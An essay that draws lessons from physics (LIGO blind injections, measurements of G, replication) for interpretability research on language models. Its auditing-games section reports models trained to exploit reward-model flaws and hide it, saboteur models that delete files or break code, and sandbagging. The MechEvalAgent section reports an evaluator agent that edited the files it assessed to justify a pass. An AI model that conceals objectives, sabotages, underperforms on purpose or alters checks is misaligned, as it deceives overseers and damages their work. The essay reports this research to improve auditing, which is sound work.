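Physicists can also plant false signals to test whether a team would recognise a real one. LIGO and Virgo, gravitational-wave observatories in the United States and Italy, did this in a run from July 2009 to October 2010. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that a few chosen members could secretly add signals to the data. The details would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete. The number of fakes could be zero, a rule that *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) also reports for an earlier run. If the analysts had known there was at least one, they could have loosened their criteria until they found it.

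In September 2010 the detectors recorded a strong candidate, nicknamed the Big Dog. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives the collaboration's account of it. Slides from GWPAW, a 2012 workshop, list a false alarm rate below one in 7,000 years, so noise had less than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing such an event during the run. The collaboration had already written a paper about the candidate when Jay Marx opened the envelope at a meeting in 2011 and revealed that it was a fake. A later LIGO talk (2017) describes the benefit of not knowing as psychological. Scientists had to take both possibilities seriously, whether they hoped for a Nobel Prize or assumed the event was a fake.

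*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise that went less smoothly. One fake signal arrived during heavy ground motion at one of the sites, and a data-quality rule excluded that period. The team had planned to check the excluded periods for strong candidates too, but learned the details of the fakes first, so they already knew where the signal was when they looked and saw that it stood out.

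### The case against blinding

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding has little place in physics. He is responding to a 2005 review by Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman, who plotted the history of four measured quantities. The measurements were closer to the published averages of their time than to the values accepted in 2005, as would happen if physicists had steered their results towards the values they expected. Golub points out that the values jumped when accuracy improved greatly, which suggests that new techniques caused the jumps. Experiments that use the same technique can share a systematic error, and would then agree with each other even if nobody had steered the results. The historical record is consistent with both explanations, and Klein and Roodman admit that it is not conclusive.

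Golub also argues that blinding makes systematic errors harder to find and can hide unexpected events. He quotes the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had found that the decay happened less than once in a million times, so the team concentrated on reducing the background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it at about a hundred times that limit. Richter changed one setting and found a signal that had been visible since the first day. A hidden signal region could cause such a delay, but here the team had relied on an earlier result, so the story is also an example of expectations misleading physicists.

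His example from KTeV is more convincing. The team had to reveal the secret sign s early, because they could not evaluate all the systematic errors without knowing which way the result moved. They kept the offset C hidden until a week before announcing the result, so they lost only part of the blinding.

Klein and Roodman think physicists can keep working after they reveal the answer, and should not publish an analysis they know to be wrong just because it was blind. In *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, Lyons (2016) gives the unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid for not changing it. His example of an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate appears at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Lyons concedes that blind analysis usually takes longer, but he also describes a case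 that suggests bias is real. Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections and chosen which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group never published another result on free quarks.

Chekanov's *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) raises a narrower objection. Strict blinding works when physicists can predict the background more precisely than they can measure it. But in some searches at the Large Hadron Collider, theory predicts the background only to within a few percent, while the data would reveal a bump of a few tenths of a percent. If a bump appears when the team opens the hidden region, they will have to investigate it with the data in view anyway. For these searches, Chekanov prefers looking at the data from the start, using standard selection rules set by others, and checking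 any surprise thoroughly afterwards.

He adds that blind analyses have produced no unexpected discoveries beyond the Standard Model in recent decades, whereas physicists found the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without them. This is weak evidence, because he does not compare how often blind and open searches succeed. He also notes that nobody can easily count the false discoveries that blinding prevented, since teams seldom publish such cases. He recommends that every paper state what kind of blinding it used, which would help whichever side is right.

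Golub's objection about the burden of blinding should matter less in interpretability. A physicist may have only one dataset, but an interpretability researcher can often explore openly on some prompts and generate new ones for a blind test. The bias probably also runs in a different direction. Barlow thinks particle physicists are biased against claiming a departure from accepted theory. Interpretability researchers seldom have an accepted value to agree with, and they have more reason to try another layer or method after finding nothing than after finding a neat circuit.

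### What an interpretability researcher can hide

| What to hide | Procedure | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Which network is trained | A colleague supplies numbered files of activations from one trained and 19 random networks | The overall size or spread of the activations |
| Which description belongs to which feature | A rater matches shuffled descriptions to sets of example texts | The rater has worked on these features before |
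| The size and sign of an effect | The code displays s × R + C | Graphs of the raw scores, or too narrow a range for C |
| Whether a model has a planted behaviour | Another team trains several models, some of them normal | Side effects of the training |

The first procedure is a blind version of the random-network test. The researcher settles on a probe and a score, applies them to all 20 files, and names the network that stands out as the trained one. A random guess would be right one time in 20, the same p-value the earlier formula gives when the trained network beats all 19 random ones. The blind version also prevents the researcher from spending more effort on the probe for the trained network.

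In the second procedure, someone who matches ten descriptions to ten features at random will get one right on average. The chance of getting at least four right is 1.9%, so even a small test can show that the descriptions carry information.

Chekanov warns that blinding is fragile when a small team has easy access to its own data, and many interpretability projects have one or two authors who can print any activation. They could have a script draw s and C and send them to a colleague to keep secret, much as the muon collaboration relied on outsiders.

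### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) summarises the design. Four human teams investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing about 50 such flaws, for example a supposed preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

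Two ways of eliciting information about the flaws from the model worked some of the time. The information appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote text from the user's point of view, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of the assistant. The original interpretability audit used an SAE that was also trained on the synthetic documents, which could have made features related to the hidden objective easier to find. An auditor without the training documents would lack this advantage.

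Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. Both tricks failed almost completely on the new model after it was trained to conceal its objective. The researchers then looked at the 20 SAE features with the most total activation on one token, and found one that was active where the model exploited the flaws. This SAE was not trained on the synthetic documents, but the researchers knew the objective when they chose the feature. In the original Llama, the same feature mostly responds to technical and scientific text, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might have passed over it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run a game and can't tell whether the feature would have helped. Giving the 20 features to someone who doesn't know the objective would test this.

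Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a later game at Anthropic with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting files or breaking code, and the other two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

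The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but these were not noticeable in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Five models are too few to establish error rates. Catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two benign models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, by the exact method used earlier for seven failures out of seven. The evidence for these particular models is much stronger, because Bowman found explicit examples of sabotage. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and warn that subtle underperformance would be much harder to detect.

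The UK's AI Security Institute studied such underperformance, called sandbagging, in a game between two of its own teams that covered ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that further training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Because the game also included benign models, it revealed that this training sometimes improved them too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as a sign of sandbagging would raise false alarms.

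These games are also hard to repeat. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that a person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for good statistics. An AI agent can start afresh each time, which is one reason to automate the auditor.

LIGO had an important advantage over all of these games because general relativity predicts what a gravitational wave should look like, so the planted signals could closely resemble real ones. Nobody knows what a hidden objective looks like when nobody planted it. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their training method made some of the saboteurs unusually willing to state their intentions. The auditors also know they are playing a game, so a closer copy of the LIGO exercise would include a saboteur in a routine audit without warning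 them.

### Pre-registration

Unlike blinding, pre-registration doesn't require anyone to keep a secret. Researchers publish a time-stamped plan that fixes the main outcomes and the method of analysis in advance, as Evaluating What Works' *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains. Blinding is more flexible, because researchers can respond to problems in the data while the answer stays hidden. A plan written before the data exist can't anticipate every problem, so most plans need amendments.

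Reblitz-Richardson dates each amendment and presents the list as a record of failures caught. Reblitz-Richardson first concluded from 11 pairs of requests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on something other than moral features, because one patch passed its detection threshold and another did not. With 23 pairs and a better comparison, Reblitz-Richardson instead found a difference of degree, since patching the moral directions alone changed refusal less than patching everything did.

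A third analysis increased the number of moral directions from 1 to 16, and the share of the full patch's effect on moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66. For refusal, the share levelled off at about 0.27, close to the 0.31 obtained from a single direction for harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, concludes that refusal in this model responds to harm and not to the broader moral content. The earlier results were already known, so the dated list cannot rule out that expectations influenced the choice of analysis. But it does show that this was the third verdict, which readers would not learn from a paper that reported only the final analysis.

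*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgements, calls any change made after the researchers saw data a fork, and reports the verdict under both the old and new choices. Readers can then see how much the change affected the verdict, as they can when an error budget lists the result under each setting.

Pre-registered rules can be faulty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lists 13 amendments and discusses a rule under which no result could have counted against the claim. Registration does not prevent bugs either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) registered four of its five experiments but retracted one reading because its code had matched records from different conditions.

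### Findings that come from looking

Some analyses can't be done blind because the researcher has to look at the data to reach a result. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that none of their techniques works when people identify signals by inspecting events one by one. Naming an SAE feature is this kind of work. There is no number to add an offset to, and hiding the texts that activate the feature would make the task impossible.

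Roodman finds the same difficulty in searches for new particles of unknown mass, where nobody knows which region to hide. He considers these searches perhaps the most vulnerable to bias. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when they scan thousands of features for something interesting, or when they notice an odd attention pattern and build a hypothesis around it.

Roodman suggests fixing the analysis on part of the data and then applying it unchanged to the whole. In interpretability it is better to leave the explored part out of the final test, because the hypothesis came from it. For example, a researcher might read 50 texts and decide that a feature marks legal disclaimers. A colleague then collects 100 new texts, half of which strongly activate the feature, and a rater who sees the texts and the description, but not the activations, tries to pick out that half. The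 rater's accuracy measures how well the description predicts activation, and every step after the first reading can be blind.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about the description. If all the disclaimers in the new texts are in formal English, the description "formal English" might score just as well. The researcher has to think of that alternative before the colleague can collect informal disclaimers to test it.

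## Replicating a finding independently

Even a blind analysis can be wrong because of a faulty instrument or a bug in the code. To find errors like these, other people have to repeat the work, and how much of it they repeat determines which errors they can find.

In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Junk and Lyons (2021) use "reproduce" for getting consistent results from the same data, methods and software, and "replicate" for an independent test with different data, a different technique, or both. A finer division is useful for claims about neural networks.

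| Type of repeat | Errors it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | Missing files, unstated settings, results that depend on the software version | Wrong formulas and wrong assumptions |
| Reanalyse the original data with new code | Bugs, and analysis choices that change the answer | Chance patterns in the data, and flaws in how the team collected them |
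| Repeat the experiment on the same object (for a network, the same weights) | Lucky samples, and faults in anything the new team rebuilt | Errors in whatever both teams share |
| Test the claim on a new object | A finding that holds only for the original network | Whether a different result is an error or a real difference |

Particle physicists routinely reproduce results. A graduate student who takes over an analysis usually starts by trying to get the previous student's answer from the same data and software. Any difference points to a fairly simple mistake. But if the original analysis made a wrong assumption, both students get the same wrong answer. Physicists also run an experiment for longer and analyse the new data separately, which leaves the systematic errors unchanged. Junk and Lyons point out that a repeat which changes part of the experiment can be more informative than an exact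 copy.

An imprecise result is easy to replicate. If one laboratory finds that an attention head restores 0.60 ± 0.14 of a behaviour and another finds 0.20 ± 0.40, the two agree within their combined uncertainty, although the second result is also consistent with no effect at all. (These figures are invented.)

Replications that look precise can still agree on a false result. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence for the Θ⁺, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark, with significances of 4 to 5 standard deviations. Six more experiments supported it over the next couple of years. Physicists then found no sign of it in larger experiments, or when they repeated one of the original studies with far more data on the same reaction at the same beam energy. They concluded that the Θ⁺ does not exist. A single fluctuation of 4 standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 30,000,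 so chance alone can't explain four of them. Junk and Lyons suggest that the causes included poor estimates of the background and teams choosing their events and the particle's mass while looking at the data.

### Rerunning interpretability projects

Reruns are the easiest of these checks to automate. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that read an interpretability project's report, run its code, try to reproduce its results, and test whether its findings hold on new data or another model. They tried it on 30 projects. Ten were AI agents' attempts to repeat published findings, ten were AI agents' answers to open questions, and ten were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

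More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this figure doesn't measure how many findings were wrong. The checklist also covers matters such as redundant code, and a project failed an item if it failed in any of three runs. Many failures came from missing packages or errors loading a model.

Other failures affected the results themselves. One AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Another project concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In one of the human-written repositories, the code for two reported experiments was missing.

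The full system, which could run the code, agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time. Versions that could only read the report, or read the code without running it, agreed about 45% of the time on average.

The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. We can estimate roughly how many failures both missed with a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures the judges found. If it caught the same share of all failures, the 118 it found are 77% of a total of about 153. The judges and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so both missed about 15. The true number missed is probably higher, because problems that are hard for one checker to see are often hard for the other. The estimate also assumes that all 51 extra failures are real. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's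 assessments highly, but the judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge.

The evaluator also needs checking. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was assessing in order to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to those files.

### Measuring gravity twice with the same balance

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of gravity between any two masses. The best experiments have stated uncertainties close to 0.001%, but their results differ by as much as 0.05%. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *Design of electrostatic feedback for an experiment to measure G*, list three possible explanations: physicists may not fully understand gravity, some experiments may have an unnoticed bias, or the stated uncertainties may be too small. To investigate the last two, they repeated an old experiment with a different team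 in a different laboratory. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France lent its apparatus, a torsion balance, to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In this balance, four cylinders stand on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip, and four heavier cylinders stand around them on a carousel. Turning the carousel makes the heavier cylinders pull the disk first one way and then the other, and the physicists measure the twisting force, or torque, by two methods. In free mode, the disk turns, and the torque is the stiffness of the strip multiplied by the angle. In servo mode, electrodes hold the disk still, and the physicists calculate the torque from the voltage needed to do so.

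If the angle readings are too large by a small fraction ε, the free-mode value of G is too high by ε, and the servo value is too low by ε because its calibration divides by the angle. The average of the two values is almost unaffected, and their difference of 2ε reveals the error. But both methods use the same calculation of the torque the cylinders should produce, so a mistake there would shift both values equally.

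The NIST team began with the original mechanical parts but built almost all the electronics and software itself. It later replaced the disk and repeated the measurement with sapphire masses as well as copper ones, according to Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*.

Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, did the analysis blind. According to NIST's news release, a colleague subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024. The team then spent two more years on the analysis, so the last part of it was not blind.

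The result, published in April 2026, is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², which is 0.0250% below the French value of 6.67554. NIST's release gives the difference as 0.0235%. The abstract in NIST's publication record for Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, gives a different result, 6.67366, which is 0.0281% below the French value. The record also omits one of the paper's authors, so the abstract probably comes from an earlier draft. Siegel (2026), in *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"*, quotes the published paper and gives 6.67387 with an uncertainty of 0.0057%. If that is a standard uncertainty and the two teams' errors are independent, the gap between the published NIST value and the French value is about four combined standard uncertainties.

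The new experiment's four separate results were also inconsistent with one another. The table shows them as listed by Kumar (2026) in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*.

| Masses | Mode | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Servo | 6.67364 | 0.0023% |
| Copper | Free | 6.67402 | 0.0030% |
| Sapphire | Servo | 6.67264 | 0.0038% |
| Sapphire | Free | 6.67364 | 0.0094% |

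The copper and sapphire results differ by 0.015% in servo mode, more than half the gap between the two laboratories, though NIST's release calls the results virtually identical. Kumar calculates that the four values scatter about 2.9 times as much as their stated uncertainties allow. The published paper includes this scatter in its error budget as "dark uncertainty", which makes its total uncertainty larger than that of the French result.

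The sapphire masses also helped characterise one error. In every configuration the torque was higher in free mode than in servo mode, by about 1.9 piconewton-metres. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so its gravitational torque was less than half as large, yet the difference between the modes was about the same. Kumar finds that a constant offset fits these data much better than an error proportional to the torque. Measurements with copper alone could not have distinguished the two, because copper's torque was nearly the same in every configuration. The offset would change the copper values by only about 0.006%, so it can't account for most of the gap with the French result.

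The team has not identified a main cause of the gap, but reusing the balance narrowed the search. A flaw that stayed the same would have shifted both results equally, so the cause must be something that changed, such as the electronics, the disk, the condition of a part, or the way each team measured and corrected for the same effects. If NIST had built a different balance, the cause could have been in any part of either one.

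Kumar also compared the four NIST results with 15 earlier measurements of G, leaving out the French one. If all the stated uncertainties were correct, a disagreement this large would have a probability of about 1 in 100 million. But the earlier measurements scatter about three times as much as their stated uncertainties predict. If all the uncertainties, including NIST's, are three times too small, the new results are unremarkable (p = 0.38). Shlyakhter proposed this kind of safety factor, and physicists can calculate it here because they have measured G so many times.

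### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) summarises their evidence and tests the finding on other models.

The Anthropic researchers gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features read activations at one layer and write to later ones. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and injected one for "green", at one position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting the feature for a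 new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

Jacopin divides the finding into three claims: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone is not evidence of planning, because a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to an edit at a single position, just before the rhyme.

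Jacopin tested these claims on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. This stress test differs from the original in several ways.

| | Anthropic's study | Jacopin's stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B |
| Transcoder | Private, 30 million features | Six public ones, 10 to 2,000 times smaller |
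| Search for features | Traced back from a particular completion | Looked for features that promote a particular word |
| End of the prompt | Before the second line | Just before the rhyme word; in later tests, before the last line |
| Strength of the intervention | Not stated | Eight strengths |
| Poems | One for the test of positions, 25 for the injection test | One to four per combination |

The first claim held up, since the intervention worked at only one position in all seven combinations. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairings from an earlier study, each combining a poem with an injected rhyme. The effect was detectable in 247 of them, and in all of those it was strongest at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. These cases are not independent, since they come from three transcoders with four poems each. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in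 only two of the seven combinations, where its probability reached 0.48 and 0.85.

The position of the effect had little to do with rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features instead, 25 of 30 also had their strongest effect on their own favoured word at the last token. Any edit there acts most directly on the next word. Only the size of the effect was specific to the rhyme features, since no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.003. An earlier paper by Jacopin described sweeps like these as replicating Anthropic's result, but the sweeps supported only the first claim.

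### Looking for a plan at the line break

The second and third claims failed every test. Interventions at the line breaks left the rhyme unchanged at all eight strengths. Jacopin also counted the active features that point to the upcoming rhyme and found they were never clearly more common at line breaks than in the middle of a line.

These first tests left the models almost nothing to plan, because only the rhyme word was missing. So Jacopin cut the poems off at the last line break and let the models write the whole final line. In Gemma, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the intervention. The effect did not last until the end of the line. For example, the steered line "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the rhyme of the original poem.

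By the measure Jacopin registered in advance, the number of Gemma's lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines repeated the injected word, and excluding lines that contain it reduces the increase from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this second measure after seeing the data, but the conclusion is the same under both, because Anthropic's figure was 70% and the experiment could have detected rates as low as about 1% to 6%, depending on the model.

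The public transcoders might lack the features that carry a plan, so Jacopin also ran a test without any transcoder. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Using activation patching, Jacopin replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break of one poem, in every layer, with those from the other. The rhyme changed to that of the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). Gemma kept to the original rhyme in only about 28% of these lines without patching, so a perfect transfer would have changed the rhyme in roughly that share. The experiment could detect an effect of 1.4%, so it was sensitive enough to detect such a transfer.

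The patched poem still contained its own third line, so Gemma could get the original rhyme from that line while writing the fourth. As in the two-pathway network, a second route can hide the effect of changing the first. In Claude, the intervention at the line break worked even though the first line was still visible. The patching result is strong evidence that the line break does not control the rhyme in Gemma as it does in Claude. But Gemma could still have a weaker or duplicate plan there.

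Jacopin calls the outcome a boundary condition and says it is not a refutation. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models tested, and planning may appear only above a certain size. A plan could also take a form that most of these tests would miss. In an earlier version of the paper, Jacopin presented improvisation as a finding, but reviewers objected, and Jacopin now claims only that the tests did not recover a plan.

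Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) supports the explanation based on model size. According to Jacopin, they reproduced rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models and found that signs of planning grow stronger from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. If both studies are right, planning becomes detectable somewhere in that range. Jacopin saw a larger effect at the last token in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B, but an effect there is not evidence of planning in either model. The differences between transcoders were also much larger than the differences between these two models. Patching the line break in the larger Qwen3 models would allow a more direct comparison, since it needs no transcoder.

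### Why a failed replication is ambiguous

When two laboratories get different values of G, at least one of them has made an error, because G is the same in France and Maryland. Junk and Lyons make a similar point about particles, since nobody has to ask whether a sample of muons is representative of muons in general. Two networks can really differ. If x₁ and x₂ are the measured values, T₁ and T₂ the true ones, and e₁ and e₂ the errors, then

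x₁ − x₂ = (T₁ − T₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

For G, the first bracket is zero. For two networks it is unknown, and the measurements alone cannot separate it from the errors.

A researcher who knows how much networks of the relevant kind vary can take this into account. If the true values have a standard deviation of τ from network to network, Bailey's formula for the distance between two results, with independent uncertainties u₁ and u₂, becomes

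z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂² + 2τ²)

Suppose an attention head restores 0.60 ± 0.14 of a behaviour in one network, and the matching head in another restores 0.20 ± 0.14. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect across networks. If τ = 0, the results are 2.0 standard errors apart. If τ = 0.2, they are only 1.2 apart, and the second result is hardly a failure to replicate. Researchers should measure τ before the replication, because otherwise whoever made the original claim can blame any failure on differences between networks. Retraining one model from several random seeds, as in the Pythia runs that Trott studied, gives τ for networks of that design, but not for differences between models such as Gemma and Claude.

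The claim can also be limited to a specific model. Jacopin's results count against "Language models plan rhymes" but don't test "Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes", and Jacopin writes that they provide no evidence about that model.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists when a model is open, because they can download an exact copy of it, but they can't repeat an experiment on a closed model at all. Jacopin had to change both the model and the method, so either could explain the different outcome. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to apply Anthropic's way of finding features to a small open model, for which Jacopin had no suitable tools, and run Jacopin's patching test on Claude, which only Anthropic can do. BIPM solved a similar problem by lending its balance. An AI company could similarly run a protocol that outsiders had fixed in advance, without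 giving them the weights.

Physicists sometimes test the consequences of a result instead of repeating it. The LSND experiment detected more electron neutrinos than expected in a beam of muon neutrinos. One explanation was a fourth kind of neutrino, which should also make some muon neutrinos disappear on the way. Experiments with other neutrino sources looked for this disappearance and excluded the values that would explain LSND's result. Similarly, if Claude chooses a rhyme at the line break, the first words of the next line should already depend on that rhyme, and outsiders could check this in its text. This evidence would be weaker than evidence from an intervention, because the first words of a line also limit which rhymes will fit.

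### Checking after publication

Some errors are found only after a paper is out. Jacopin's earlier paper reported that rhyme features were active at the last token, with strengths of up to 0.98, but the code had read the activations from the wrong place in the network. Rerunning it would have given the same numbers. Jacopin found the mistake by checking how well the transcoder reconstructed the activations it was trained on. With the correct input, the rhyme features were not active at all. A second version of the paper carries the correction. In another case, a software change moved one of Jacopin's main results from 0.777 to 0.687 even though the model's weights were identical. Rerunning the code does expose this kind of change.

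Lan and colleagues, who argued for auditing standards after the group-multiplication dispute, propose continuous review, in which findings are still checked after publication. Automated reruns could do part of this checking quickly. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for each human-written repository, while the human judges often needed more than three. For rhyme planning, the record would need a separate entry for each of the three claims in each model, because a single label such as "replicated" or "failed" would be wrong for at least one of them.

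## Deciding how much error accounting a claim needs

Few researchers have time to run every check in the previous sections on every claim. Particle physicists have limited time too, but they mostly hold all discoveries to one standard, an excess of 5 standard deviations (5σ). Background fluctuations alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million cases. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the threshold as a convention that grew out of experience with systematic errors and with searches in many places at once.

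*Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) proposes a graded standard instead. The required significance would depend on how surprising the claim is, how much it matters, how many places the physicists searched and how much systematic errors affect the result. As a starting point for discussion, Lyons suggests 3σ for the production of single top quarks, which accepted theory predicted, 4σ for a muon anomaly that disagrees with theory, 5σ for the Higgs boson, and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

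A high threshold helps only if σ is right. If systematic errors dominate and the physicists have underestimated them by half, a 5σ result is actually 2.5σ, and the probability of a fluctuation that large is about 20,000 times higher. Lyons describes a test from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to work out how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to undermine the claim, and then ask whether that is plausible. For the attention head that restores 0.60 ± 0.14 of a behaviour, the effect is 4.3 standard errors from zero. The error would have to be 2.1 times as large to reduce that distance to 2 standard errors. Bailey's records suggest a safety factor of about 1.9 for particle physics and 3.7 for physical constants, so the effect would stay above 2 standard errors with the first factor but not with the second.

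### What the checks cost

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being wrong, a check would expose the error with probability d, and acting on the wrong claim would cost L. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth its cost c if

p × d × L > c

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, a researcher who would lose ten working days to a false lead should spend at most a day and a half on the check. If a company will use the claim to decide whether to release a model, L may be so large that almost any informative check is worth running.

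The order of the checks also matters, because a claim that fails an early check may not need the later ones. Suppose a null test takes one hour and exposes a problem 20% of the time, while retraining an SAE takes 100 hours and exposes one 50% of the time. Starting with the null test takes 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 81 hours on average, and the reverse order takes 100.5 hours. The best order ranks checks by their chance of finding a problem per hour, highest first. In practice that usually means running the quickest checks first, since the time checks take varies much more than their chance of finding a problem.

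*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates that several null models, such as rotated activations or shuffled labels, take one forward pass or less to run, and notes that resampling can reuse saved activations. That estimate leaves out the more resource-intensive checks. Barez and colleagues concede that their own evaluation protocol, which includes several random seeds and studies of human users, may require too many resources for large-scale work. Training a cross-layer transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours.

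The table lists the main checks roughly in order of increasing effort. A published mechanism also needs the checks for an exploratory observation, and a release decision needs all of them.

| Check | Main cost | First needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the target quantity and the inputs tested | Minutes | Exploratory observation |
| Look at random examples as well as the best ones | Minutes | Exploratory observation |
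| Run the method on a random network or shuffled labels | About one extra pass | Exploratory observation |
| Resample the prompts | Little, with saved activations | Published mechanism |
| Run a positive control in the same model | A few more runs | Published mechanism |
| Vary the template, contrast, ablation and metric | Many more runs | Published mechanism |
| Test a prediction blind on new inputs | A colleague's time | Published mechanism |
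| Retrain the SAE from other seeds | Up to thousands of GPU-hours | Published mechanism, if it names particular features |
| Audit models with planted problems | Training runs and a second team | Release decision |
| Have outsiders replicate the finding | Weeks, and access to the model | Release decision |
| Monitor the method after release | Continuous | Release decision |

### An exploratory observation

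Olah and Jermyn think early work needs even less formality than this. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they argue that interpretability has no established paradigm and should expect to rely on qualitative results much more than a mature science does. Robert Hooke needed no error bars to report cells under a microscope, because the pattern was too complex to be noise or a flaw in the lens. They call this the signal of structure, meaning structure in the observations that can't have come from the measurement or anything else except the object being studied. Their neural network example is the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons. Such a finding holds up even if someone cherry-picked it, since cells would be real however many dull objects Hooke had looked at first.

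Olah and Jermyn also think that measuring too early can mislead. A researcher may define a metric and measure it carefully, with error bars, without showing that it tracks the property of interest. In their own work on SAEs, one change to training looked promising in summary statistics, and they discovered the problem only when they looked at the features.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses saliency maps to show that looking can mislead too. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights were randomised, and the maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Their structure came from the photograph. Olah and Jermyn discuss the same case and accept that a researcher has to rule out every other source of structure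 before relying on the signal of structure. Testing a random network is the most direct way to do that, so even their standard requires one of the checks that take little work.

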